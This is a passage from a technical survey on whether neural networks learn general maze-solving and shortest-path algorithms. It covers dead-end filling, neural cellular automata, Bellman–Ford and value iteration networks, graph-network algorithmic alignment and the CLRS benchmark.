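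The start-cell test is further evidence that DT-Net's ability to solve mazes breaks down. In a loop-free maze, both goals require the same output wherever the walk begins, so a wrong goal cannot explain DT-Net's errors there.

Training the published DT-Net further on small mazes with loops would be a more direct test. If the network has a goal separate from its method, a little training might change the goal and leave the method intact, and the network should then solve large mazes with loops too. If it has only a rule for trees, it would have to learn a new rule, which might not work on large mazes. The retraining experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because those networks started from random weights.

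Researchers could also look inside the network for a quantity that represents a goal, such as the length of a route. If the network has a goal, changing that quantity during a run should make it produce a different kind of route by the same method. Plain dead-end filling has no such quantity, because each cell only counts its open neighbours.

### Cellular automata that find shortest routes

Local rules can solve mazes with loops. The flood that Earle and colleagues wrote by hand finds the shortest route in any maze, and if several routes tie, it marks them all. *The Jaccia and Jacciata Cellular Automata* describes two other hand-written rules. Jaccia starts with the whole maze filled and settles on all the routes between two points, much as dead-end filling does. Jacciata settles on the shortest route, but its result is undefined if several routes tie for shortest.

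Earle and colleagues trained neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network serves as the local update rule, on mazes with loops. They placed empty and wall tiles at random on a 16×16 grid until the target was reachable, which usually produces loops because even a 2×2 block of empty tiles is one. Their best network with shared weights and 48 channels marked the route exactly in 97% of new 16×16 mazes. On 32×32 mazes it scored 89% on a measure of pixel error relative to a blank output. A similar network without weight sharing needed twice as many channels to reach 82%.

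However, the routes in these mazes are short, averaging about 9 tiles in the smaller mazes and 13 in the larger. Earle and colleagues made the task harder by repeatedly altering the training mazes and keeping those on which the network did worst. The average training route grew to about 24 tiles, and the score of a 128-channel network on 32×32 mazes rose from 90% to 97%. The learned networks' activations weaken as they spread from both ends, so the networks don't appear to run the hand-written flood.

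*Neural Cellular Maze Solver*, an undated web article by Endo and Yasuoka, describes an even smaller network, with about 6,200 weights. Each cell reads only itself and its four neighbours, and has a 50% chance of updating at each step. To make the training mazes, Endo and Yasuoka started with mazes without loops, then added walls and openings at random. Where routes tied, the target was the one through the lower part of the maze. After about 100 steps, the network solved over 99% of 1,000 test mazes exactly.

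The network can choose the wrong route if the maze changes during a run. In one demonstration, the left route took 17 steps and the right route 21, and the network correctly chose the left. Endo and Yasuoka then edited the maze so that the left route took 25 steps, but the network kept to it. The network solves the edited maze correctly when it starts from a blank state, so it is not path independent, meaning that its answer depends on its earlier state. This happened even though its training carried states over from one maze to the next to prepare it for sudden changes.

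A likely reason is that both routes look correct from close up. Every cell on either route has a route cell on each side, so the network can only tell which route to drop by comparing their lengths. The problem can't arise in a loop-free maze, which has only one route.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a network on much larger mazes. They trained its roughly 10,000 weights on the same kind of loop-free 9×9 mazes as DT-Net, and it solved all 1,000 of the 201×201 mazes they tried after 13,000 steps. Activity spreads along all the paths at once, then waves run back from the dead ends and remove them. This resembles dead-end filling, and a network that only removed dead ends would fail on mazes with loops. The paper reports no test on such mazes, which would show whether the network compares routes.

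They trained a second, larger network on 1,000 mazes of size 30×30, which often had several valid routes and whose shortest routes were at least 110 cells long. It scored 94.7% when the training targets came from breadth-first search, but only 86.6% when they came from A*, a search method that also uses an estimate of the remaining distance. Both methods find shortest routes, so the gap may partly reflect how they break ties. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because only the breadth-first training included rotated and reflected copies of the mazes. In one example, the network settled on a valid but overlong route, replaced it with a shorter one, and finally found the shortest. Endo and Yasuoka's network did not replace a complete route with a better one in the edited maze.

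The training loss can also reward this comparison directly. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) adds a penalty for the difference in length between the predicted route and the true one. The paper reports better results than earlier models, but in its main design each cell learns where on the grid to read from, so updates are no longer strictly local.

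The second network of Etcheverry and colleagues can handle loops, but they trained and tested it on mazes of the same size. Their first network extrapolates to mazes hundreds of times larger, but only mazes without loops. Earle and colleagues tested a network on larger mazes with loops, but they only doubled the width, and the routes were short. None of these experiments shows a strictly local network learning shortest routes on small mazes with loops and then finding long shortest routes in much larger ones.

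## Shortest paths by repeated Bellman updates

A local rule can find shortest routes in mazes of any size, with or without loops, if each cell stores a number instead of a bit. One such rule, the Bellman update, resets a node's estimated distance to the goal using its neighbours' estimates. Repeating it gives the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which Richard Bellman and Lester Ford published in the 1950s.

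### The update on the example graph

Let d(i) be the estimated cost of getting from node i to the goal, and let w(i, j) be the cost of stepping from i to its neighbour j. The goal's estimate is always 0. Every other node starts at infinity, and in each round all of them update at once to

d(i) = min over neighbours j of ( w(i, j) + d(j) )

The table shows the estimates for the example graph with the extra edge D–E, where every step costs 1.

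| Round | G | B | A | E | S | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Nothing changes in round 4, so the estimates have reached a fixed point. A walker at S can now find the shortest route, S–A–B–G, by always stepping to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. At A, the walker chooses B over the six-step route through C because the estimated distance to G is 1 + 1 = 2 through B and 1 + 3 = 4 through C. Dead-end filling does not compare distances, so it leaves both routes open.

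With equal step costs, the update behaves like a flood from the goal. When costs vary, an estimate stays provisional until no lower-cost route can still arrive, whereas a flood never revises a cell it has already reached. Suppose the step between A and B costs 10. A's estimate becomes 11 in round 2, but lower estimates are also spreading around the other side of the loop, reaching D in round 3 and C in round 4. A drops to 5 in round 5, and S gets its final value of 6 in round 6.

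The walker also has to add the length of the next step to the neighbour's number. At A, B is still the neighbour with the lowest number, but the path through B has length 10 + 1 = 11, while the path through C has length 1 + 4 = 5.

### Why the estimates are right

After k rounds, each node holds the lowest total weight of any walk to the goal with at most k steps, or infinity if there is no such walk. This is true at the start, when only the goal itself can reach the goal in zero steps. Suppose it is true after k − 1 rounds. A walk of at most k steps from i begins with a step to some neighbour j and continues for at most k − 1 steps. The lowest total weight for the rest of the walk is d(j), so the minimum of w(i, j) + d(j) over all neighbours j is the lowest total weight of any walk from i with at most k steps.

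If a walk visits the same node twice, cutting out the loop between the two visits doesn't increase the walk's total weight unless the loop's total weight is negative. Without such negative cycles, some minimum-weight walk visits no node twice. In a graph of n nodes, that walk has at most n − 1 steps, so n − 1 rounds are always enough. The example has seven nodes and needs all six rounds when A–B has weight 10, but only three when every step has weight 1.

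If a negative cycle leads to the goal, each lap lowers the walk's total weight, so no shortest walk exists. A program can detect this by running one more round, because an estimate still changes in round n only if there is a negative cycle. Edges with negative weights must be one-way, because a walker could go back and forth along a two-way edge and lower the total each time.

The same reasoning shows that repeated Bellman updates correct wrong starting estimates if all steps have positive costs and every node can reach the goal. A wrong value can persist only by passing from node to node, and each pass adds the cost of a step, so it eventually becomes too large to be the minimum at any node. The updates are therefore path independent under these conditions. In the example with equal costs, starting every node at 0 instead of infinity still gives the right values after three rounds. Many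 programs also keep a node's old estimate if it is lower, and this version can't correct an estimate that is too low.

When Endo and Yasuoka lengthened the route their small maze network was using, the network kept to it even though a shorter one was available. Bellman updates would eventually have switched to the shorter route. However, they never settle if the goal becomes unreachable. If the edge B–G disappeared after round 4, the remaining nodes would keep computing their costs from one another's outdated estimates, and those costs would rise forever.

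### Compared with dead-end filling

| | Dead-end filling | Bellman updates |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per cell | One bit | A number |
| Finds a shortest route in | Loop-free mazes | Any graph without negative cycles |
| Output | The route between one start and one goal | The cheapest route to the goal from every cell |
| Rounds needed | Depth of the deepest side branch | Most steps on any cell's cheapest route |

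(If a cell has several equally cheap routes, the last entry counts the one with the fewest steps.)

Bellman updates don't depend on the start, so one run works for every starting cell. If the walker in the looped example begins at D instead of S, it can use the same numbers to follow D–E–B–G. Dead-end filling would have to run again, because the first run might have closed the new start.

### Value iteration and discounting

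The Bellman update also works when moves have uncertain results. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by a set of states, the actions available, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability of each next state. Value iteration gives each state a value V(s) and repeatedly updates it to

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The shortest-path update is the special case in which each action leads to a known neighbour, the reward is minus the length of the step, and γ is 1. V is then −d, so maximizing V minimizes d.

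If γ is below 1, every round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size. If two sets of values differ by at most x in any state, the expected next values for any one action also differ by at most x, because both are averages with the same weights. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γx, and adding the reward doesn't change it, since the reward is the same in both calculations. Choosing the best action doesn't increase the difference either, because the maxima of two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between corresponding entries.

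Let V* be the fixed point. It is one of the two sets in this argument and doesn't change, so

largest error after k rounds ≤ γ^k × largest error at the start

Suppose γ is 0.9, all rewards are between 0 and 1, and the values start at 0. No true value can exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the error after k rounds is at most 10 × 0.9^k, which falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. With γ = 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and the bound takes 917 rounds to fall below 0.01.

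In practice V* is unknown, but we can still bound the error, which is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the latest round. If γ = 0.9 and the largest change is 0.001, no value is off by more than 0.009.

In the example graph, the actual error can equal the bound. If the step into G earns a reward of 1, every other step earns nothing, and γ = 0.9, the true values are 1 for B, 0.9 for A and E, and 0.81 for S, C and D. After two rounds of updates starting from zero, S still has the value 0, so the largest error is 0.81, which equals the bound of 0.9². After the third round, the error is zero everywhere, but the bound is still 0.729.

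Discounting keeps the values small however large the maze is, but it makes distant cells hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.9, a cell 100 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.00003, and the next cell's value differs by only about 0.000003. That difference is enough to find the right direction with exact arithmetic, but a neural network with small errors in its weights may get it wrong.

### Building the update into a network

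In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) turned value iteration into a recurrent block, observing that one round on a grid amounts to a convolution followed by a maximum. The convolution has one output channel per action, which computes the value of taking that action at every cell. For the action "move right", the ideal 3×3 kernel would have the discount factor γ at the right-hand neighbour and zeros elsewhere. The maximum across the channels then gives each cell its new value.

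The full network works as follows:

1. The input is an image with one channel for obstacles and one for the goal, together with the agent's position.
2. Two convolutional layers turn the image into a reward map, with one number per cell.
3. The block combines the reward map with the current values, applies the convolution and takes the maximum. It repeats this K times with the same weights.
4. The network picks out the action values at the agent's current cell, and a final layer turns them into probabilities for the eight directions of movement.

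Feeding in the reward map at every iteration is a form of recall. The number of iterations, K, was set in proportion to the map size so that information from the goal could reach every cell, with 10 iterations for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28.

For training, they generated 5,000 maps with random obstacles and computed seven shortest routes on each. The network learned to predict the next move at every cell along these routes, without being given the correct rewards, transitions or values. They then let it move step by step through new maps of the same size, and counted a run as successful if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network and a fully convolutional one whose first filters spanned the whole map.

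| Map size | Value iteration network | Convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network had a slightly lower error on individual moves than the value iteration network (0.09 against 0.11), but it failed on many more routes. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the value iteration network makes its mistakes where they matter less. For example, when two routes are equally short, taking the one that differs from the reference route counts as a wrong move but doesn't make the path longer.

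Reusing the weights helped here too. On 16×16 maps, giving each of the 20 iterations its own weights lowered success from 99.3% to 95.6%. With a fifth of the training data, the same change lowered it from 98.2% to 91.9%.

The network can also learn its reward map from raw pictures. Trained without obstacle labels on overhead images of Mars, where steep slopes were the obstacles, it succeeded on 84.8% of routes. An exact planner succeeded on 90.3% when it used obstacle maps from a classifier trained on such labels.

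### Walls that the kernel ignores

The learned reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The penalty at obstacles is necessary because the kernels are the same at every cell. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out that convolution makes the transition probabilities independent of position. "Move right" therefore reads the value of the cell to the right even if that cell is a wall. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) calls it problematic to assume that every action is available everywhere.

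A fixed wall penalty that works on small maps may be too small for a large maze, where detours can be longer. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 for entering an open cell and 1 for entering a wall cell, with no discounting. One wall cell then carries the same penalty as 100 open cells. If going around the wall cell adds 200 steps, the path through it has the higher value.

One solution is to give each cell its own kernel. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) makes the transition probabilities depend on the cell, which matches the Bellman equation more closely. A cell beside a wall can then exclude the move into the wall.

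### From dozens of iterations to thousands

Long routes require many planning iterations, and ordinary training has to store the result of each one to compute gradients. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoided this storage by computing gradients from the fixed-point equation, as equilibrium networks do. The resources needed to compute gradients then no longer grow with the number of planning iterations. On maps from 15×15 to 49×49, about 15 iterations of a separate solver were enough for the gradient calculation.

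They applied this method to the original network and to several variants. One variant, ConvGPPN, replaces the maximum with learned gates that control how the old state and the reward map combine. In a robot-arm task on 36×36 maps, average success rose from 71% to 94% for ConvGPPN but fell from 75% to 56% for the original design. The gradient is accurate only if the forward run gets close enough to its fixed point, so the method can do worse with too few iterations.

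ConvGPPN no longer performs a Bellman update, since it takes no maximum over actions. Its strong results indicate that planning well doesn't require the exact form of value iteration. Its internal computation is also less certain, because a learned gate could implement many different rules.

Other researchers kept the maximum and changed how gradients travel. Wang et al. (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, added shortcuts across layers, along with gates that control the flow of information, which made it possible to train hundreds of layers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, introduced the Dynamic Transition Value Iteration Network (DT-VIN) to train even deeper networks.

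DT-VIN computes a separate kernel for each cell from the nearby map. A single convolutional layer produces all the kernels and needs only 4 × 3⁴ = 324 weights. Every cell still follows the same local rule, since two cells with the same surroundings get the same kernel. The 5,000 layers repeat this update.

A softmax function makes each kernel's weights positive and makes them sum to 1, so the kernel computes a weighted average. In the 2024 preprint of *Scaling Value Iteration Networks*, the version without softmax failed on every task because its gradients grew until the numbers overflowed. The contraction argument suggests that softmax helps because averages can't enlarge the differences between two sets of values, whereas unrestricted kernels can enlarge them at every iteration.

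DT-VIN's training loss also covers the outputs of some intermediate layers, chosen according to the length of the shortest route. This gives early layers a more direct training signal. Applying a loss to every layer did worse than using no intermediate losses, probably because it penalizes layers before information from the goal can reach them.

The preprint compares the designs on 100×100 mazes, using the best depth for each design. The columns group the test cases by shortest-path length.

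| Network | 1–600 steps | 600–1,200 steps | 1,200–1,800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPPN | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway value iteration network | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

The best depth was 5,000 for DT-VIN and 600 for the others. With 3×3 kernels, 600 iterations can't carry information along a route of more than 600 steps, which largely explains the zeros. The older designs have other problems too. The original network failed on every route longer than 30 steps even in 15×15 mazes, and neither it nor GPPN improved clearly with more layers. DT-VIN did improve with depth, but its success fell when the researchers replaced its separate kernels with a fixed one.

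Training DT-VIN with 600 layers on 35×35 mazes used 53.3 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 4.2 for the original network. Training also requires the length of each maze's shortest route, so a conventional algorithm has to solve the training mazes first. The published 2025 version adds tests on continuous control and lunar rover navigation.

### What the designers supply

The table separates the parts that researchers build into each system from those that training determines.

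| System | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration | The update, rewards and transitions | Nothing |
| Value iteration network | Local kernels, maximum over channels, repetition | Reward map, kernel weights, final choice of move |
| ConvGPPN | Local convolution, repetition, recall | Reward map, how each state changes |
| DT-VIN | Maximum, repetition, kernels that add up to 1 | Reward map, how a cell's surroundings determine its kernel |
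| DT-Net | Local convolution, repetition, recall | The whole update rule |

Some recent systems learn even less of the planning procedure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs ordinary value iteration on a small graph of checkpoints. Some of its inputs are learned, including estimates of the rewards along each edge. Each planning call runs five rounds of updates, so with values starting at zero, a plan can account for at most five edges. In *Neural Value Iteration* (2025), neural networks represent the values, and a hand-written loop repeats the updates until the value at the starting point converges.

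The researchers built the main operation of the Bellman update, the maximum over actions, into value iteration networks, and training found rewards and transitions that make it useful. The networks' success therefore isn't evidence that training discovers the update by itself. The learned computation can also differ from value iteration on the real maze. The network of Tamar and colleagues had ten action channels for eight directions, so its channels need not correspond to actual moves. Its kernels could also have weights that no set of probabilities could have, so the error bound for value iteration doesn't automatically apply.

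DT-Net had no such operation built in, and on loop-free mazes it learned something close to dead-end filling. Graph networks trained to imitate Bellman–Ford fall between these cases, because their designers often build in the minimum but leave the network to learn the rest of the update. The Bellman update is also easier to describe as search than dead-end filling is, because the minimum compares alternative routes by length at each node.

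The DT-VIN results don't measure logical extrapolation either, because the researchers chose a depth for each maze size and trained on mazes of that size. Researchers could train DT-VIN on 15×15 mazes with loops and run it for 5,000 iterations on 100×100 mazes to test whether a network with the maximum built in learns rewards and kernels that stay correct over much longer routes.

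## Why message-passing networks match dynamic programming

A graph network with a built-in minimum operation can carry out Bellman updates by learning to add two numbers. This addition is the same in a graph of any size, which is the main reason to expect that a network trained to find shortest paths on small graphs could also find them on large ones.

### The two updates side by side

The message function M, the aggregation and the state function U of a message-passing network each have a counterpart in the Bellman update.

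| Part | Message-passing network | Bellman update |
|---|---|---|
| State of node i | h(i), a list of numbers | d(i), one number |
| Edge data | e(i, j) | w(i, j), the cost of the step |
| Message from j to i | M(h(i), h(j), e(i, j)), learned | d(j) + w(i, j) |
| Aggregation | Chosen by the designers | Minimum |
| New state | U, learned | The minimum itself |

If the aggregation is a minimum, M only has to add the neighbour's number to the cost of the step, and U only has to pass the result on. Take the looped example graph with a cost of 10 for A–B. In round 5, node A receives 12 + 1 = 13 from S, 1 + 10 = 11 from B and 4 + 1 = 5 from C. The minimum then sets its estimate to 5. (A zero-cost edge from each node to itself keeps the goal's estimate at 0.)

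The Bellman update uses dynamic programming, which solves a problem by combining the solutions of smaller problems of the same kind. Here each smaller problem is to find the lowest-weight walk from a neighbour using one fewer step.

An ordinary feed-forward network that reads the whole graph as one list of numbers would have a much harder task. It would have to learn which numbers belong to neighbouring nodes, how to compare routes at every node, and how to repeat the comparison. Because it has separate weights for each node, what it learns about one node doesn't carry over to the others.

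### Algorithmic alignment

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) turns this comparison into a definition. The paper first proves that a large enough feed-forward network can represent any function that a graph network can. So if graph networks do better on new problems, it must be because they learn the right function more easily, not because they can represent more functions.

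Suppose a network consists of n learned modules, and that it would carry out a procedure g if its modules computed the functions f₁ to fₙ. Let C(f) be the number of training examples a module needs to learn f to within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The network is algorithmically aligned with g at level M if

n × (the largest C(fᵢ)) ≤ M

A lower M means better alignment. If a network has seven modules and none needs more than 1,000 examples, M can be 7,000. With a single large module, n is 1, but that module has to learn the entire procedure, including its loops, so its C can be very large.

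Under certain assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that M examples are enough for the network to learn g, with an error and a failure probability proportional to ε and δ, respectively. The main assumption is that the modules learn one after another, each trained to output the correct result of its own step. Small changes in the data must also have only small effects on what the modules learn and output.

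For example, to add up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, a graph network learns the squared difference once and applies it to every pair. A feed-forward network has to learn it separately for each pair, so the upper bound on the number of examples it needs is about ℓ² times larger. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that the feed-forward network needs that many more examples.

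Xu and colleagues trained whole networks on final answers only. One task is a game in which a player has to defeat a particular one of ten monsters at the lowest total cost. The player may challenge only monsters stronger than the last one defeated, and the cost of each challenge is the distance travelled times the difference in level. This is a shortest-path problem in which the network also has to learn the costs.

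Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds for this game. Graph networks scored 95% with seven iterations and 94% with four, but did not generalize well with fewer than four. Xu and colleagues explain the result with a version of the algorithm that works from both ends and meets in the middle, which takes half as many rounds. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't show which version the network learned.

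The aligned network also benefited more from extra data. When the training set grew from 40,000 to 80,000 games, the test accuracy of the four-iteration network rose by 23%, while that of Deep Sets, which processes each object separately and adds up the results, rose by 0.2%.

Dynamic programming doesn't suit every task. Xu and colleagues built a network that goes through every subset of six numbers to decide whether any of them adds up to zero. It scored 98%, far higher than the graph networks.

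The test games had the same number of monsters as the training games. The experiments therefore support the claim that aligned networks need fewer examples, but they don't show that these networks work on larger problems.

### Why the minimum belongs in the aggregation

The graph networks in those experiments summed their messages, which is a poor choice for larger graphs. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the small feed-forward networks that compute M and U.

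These networks usually consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Far enough from the training data, units stop switching on or off, so the output changes along a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, and proved it for an idealized network with two layers and infinite width. A network trained on x² for small x will therefore be badly wrong for large x. A network trained on a linear function can extrapolate it correctly if the training data cover all directions.

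The message d(j) + w(i, j) is linear, but taking the minimum over neighbors is not. If the network aggregates messages with a minimum, training only has to find the linear part. If it uses a sum or a mean instead, M and U also have to reproduce the effect of the minimum, and they may do so in a way that works only on the training graphs.

For example, suppose all the training graphs are simple paths with steps of cost 1. A node at distance d, somewhere between the goal and the far end, has one neighbour at d − 1 and one at d + 1. Once the distances are correct, it receives the messages d and d + 2. Their sum is 2d + 2, so halving the sum and then subtracting 1 gives the right answer, as does subtracting 1 from the mean. The table shows what these rules give for nodes at distance 5 with more neighbours, only one of which is nearer to the goal.

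| Neighbours | Messages | Minimum | Half the sum, minus 1 | Mean, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5, 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 and five 7s | 5 | 19 | 5.67 |
| 20 | 5 and nineteen 7s | 5 | 68 | 5.9 |

The sum grows with the number of neighbours, so its error quickly becomes large. The mean has a smaller error, but the node passes it on to its neighbours in the next round. A more flexible network could approximate the minimum from a sum by giving low costs much more weight than high ones, but this requires a nonlinear function that the network would have to extrapolate to new costs and new numbers of neighbours.

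Xu and colleagues therefore propose that networks extrapolate well when their designers build in the nonlinear parts of the task, so that the networks have only the linear parts to learn. They prove this in the idealized setting for a simple task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node in a graph has. Networks that add everything up fail to extrapolate on this task, while those with a built-in maximum succeed if the training graphs are varied enough.

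The evidence for shortest paths is experimental. Building in the minimum made more difference on graphs with new sizes, structures or edge weights than on graphs like those in training. Errors were lowest when the training graphs were neither very sparse nor very dense. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks learn degenerate solutions from graphs at either extreme. The rules for paths in the table are solutions of this kind.

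### From 20 nodes to 1,500

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues compared aggregators in networks trained to imitate algorithms step by step. Each network learned breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford at the same time. At every step it had to predict which nodes the search had reached, along with each node's current distance from a source and its predecessor, the neighbour just before it on the best route found so far. These intermediate targets are called hints. A separate output predicted when to stop.

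The training set had 100 graphs of 20 nodes from each of seven families, including trees, grids and several kinds of random graph. The edge weights were random, so the shortest route was almost always unique. The table gives the share of correct predecessors at the last step, and the mean squared error of the distances on the largest of these test graphs.

| Aggregator | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Distance error, 100 nodes |
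|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% | 0.238 |
| Mean | 93.2% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 91.58 |
| Sum | 80.5% | 52.1% | 37.3% | Infinite |

On 20-node graphs, taking the mean of the neighbours' messages works nearly as well as taking the maximum, but on 100 nodes it gets fewer than half as many predecessors right as the maximum. When the network added the messages instead, the sums grew until the distances were useless. Networks that used attention to weight the neighbours also did worse than the maximum, and the standard version scored 44.9% on 100 nodes. A network that takes a maximum can compute a minimum by reversing signs, since the minimum of 5 and 11 is minus the maximum of −5 and −11.

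The accuracy of the network that used the maximum kept falling as graphs grew, to 76.5% at 500 nodes and 67.7% at 1,500. These figures measure accuracy per node, but a ten-step route needs ten correct predecessors. If errors were independent, only about 2% of such routes would be entirely correct at 1,500 nodes. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but the network clearly wasn't running Bellman–Ford exactly.

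The hints for Bellman–Ford and breadth-first search helped only in combination. A network trained on final predecessors alone scored 95.6% on 20 nodes and 78.8% on 100. Adding only the Bellman–Ford hints lowered the score on 20 nodes to 78.3% and raised the score on 100 only slightly, to 81.1%. Veličković and colleagues attribute the advantage of learning both algorithms to their shared subroutines.

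They also trained a network on trees alone. A tree has no competing routes, so finding a node's predecessor only requires identifying the neighbour nearer to the source. The network still got 91.4% of predecessors right on 100-node grids, which have many loops, whereas DT-Net had learned a rule that fails on loops. The built-in maximum and the distance hints may have led the network towards a more general rule, although scores for single nodes are more forgiving than scores for whole mazes. Its accuracy was only 64.0% on graphs made of four densely connected groups.

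### What the two computations share

The match extends beyond Bellman–Ford. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, describe a template that covers both message passing and dynamic programming. It has three steps:

1. Copy the data needed for each message to the place where the message forms, such as an edge.
2. Combine the data into the message.
3. Gather the messages at the node that receives them.

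Bellman–Ford adds in step 2 and takes a minimum in step 3. Graph networks use learned functions of real numbers in step 2 and a sum, maximum or similar operation in step 3.

The two kinds of arithmetic obey similar laws. Ordinary multiplication distributes over addition, so 2 × (3 + 5) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 5. In the same way, addition distributes over the minimum, so 2 + min(3, 5) equals min(2 + 3, 2 + 5), and both are 5. Because of this law, a node can discard longer routes and send only its best estimate.

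*Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that Dudzik and Veličković illustrate the link without giving a full formal proof. The template did suggest a change in architecture, however. Some algorithms produce a result for every pair of nodes instead of every node. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, for example, finds the distance from i to j by comparing routes through every possible intermediate node k:

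d(i, j) = min over k of ( d(i, k) + d(k, j) )

Each candidate involves three nodes but standard messages involve only two, so Dudzik and Veličković added messages for every triple of nodes. Their networks connect every node to every other, so a graph of 100 nodes has 10,000 pairs but a million triples.

They tested the change on tasks from CLRS, a benchmark of textbook algorithms. On problems outside the training distribution, it raised their larger network's average accuracy over six tasks from 35.2% to 39.4%. For Floyd–Warshall, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 9.0%. The better-aligned network was more accurate, as the theory predicts, but it was still far from executing the algorithm.

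### When training must find the rule

Alignment means that suitable weights exist and that each module's part is easy to learn, but other weights may fit the training data equally well. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived conditions that rule out those weights.

Nerem and colleagues start with a network that has a built-in minimum and only five trainable numbers. Many settings of these numbers carry out the Bellman update. For example, the network can double all the costs before taking the minimum and halve the result afterwards. They prove that eight tiny graphs, each with one or two edges, are enough to rule out every setting that doesn't carry out the update. If the network's errors on these graphs are small, its errors on one Bellman update are proportionally small on every graph.

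Larger networks have more ways to fit the data, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every nonzero weight. They calculate how many nonzero weights K rounds of Bellman–Ford require, then show that no network can solve the chosen training graphs accurately with fewer. A network whose total loss is close enough to the minimum must therefore carry out those K rounds, up to a small error. The minimum is known, so researchers can check whether a trained network is close to it. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights, so in practice Nerem and colleagues penalize the sizes of the weights. They report that networks trained this way extrapolate.

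The guarantee covers graphs of any size, but only K rounds. If K is 2 and the goal is 40 steps away, the network has to run 20 times on its own output, and its errors can compound. An error of 1% per run could grow to 22% after 20 runs, and after 200 runs the estimate could be more than seven times the true value.

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with a penalty that gradient descent can use directly, and its training set doesn't need to grow with the graphs. The paper extends the reasoning to other dynamic programs, including the one that computes the edit distance between two strings. For Bellman–Ford, it assumes a network with exactly K layers that aggregates a single number at each node.

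An architecture can also express an algorithm in a form that doesn't use the architecture's ability to update all the nodes at once. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, the instructions for Bellman–Ford handle one node at a time, so a graph of 100 nodes takes 9,900 updates in sequence instead of 99 parallel rounds. The instructions also require a limit on the number of neighbours per node.

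Without guarantees of this kind, a network that fits every hint perfectly can still fail. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 copies of a network that can express the breadth-first update in a single iteration. Six of them failed on graphs that were both deep and dense, although all six had reproduced every training hint.

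## Running learned graph algorithms on larger graphs

The usual test of a learned graph algorithm is to train a network on small graphs and run it on larger ones. Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, assembled thirty algorithms for this purpose from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. They range from sorting and string matching to shortest paths. (CLRS stands for the initials of the textbook's four authors.)

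### Thirty algorithms on sixteen nodes

CLRS represents every problem as a graph. In sorting, for example, each list element is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order. Most networks tested on CLRS pass messages between all pairs of nodes, even those with no edge between them in the original graph.

Each training example includes hints, the intermediate states of the textbook algorithm. Insertion sort, for example, takes the elements one by one and puts each in its place among those already sorted. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints describe 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The network predicts the next hint at every iteration, and the training loss adds its errors on the hints to its error on the final answer. During training, it receives the correct hint as input about half the time and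 its own prediction otherwise. During testing, it always receives its own prediction, although the benchmark still sets the number of iterations to the number of steps the algorithm took.

For each algorithm in the benchmark, networks train on 1,000 examples with 16 nodes each, and the main test uses 64 nodes. In 2022, a standard message-passing network scored over 90% on nearly all of eight representative algorithms at 16 nodes. At 64 nodes, it averaged 45% across the benchmark's eight types of algorithm, scoring 12% on sorting and 3% on string matching. The best network in the comparison, a pointer graph network, passes messages only along edges that the input or the hints pick out, and it averaged 51% on the same measure.

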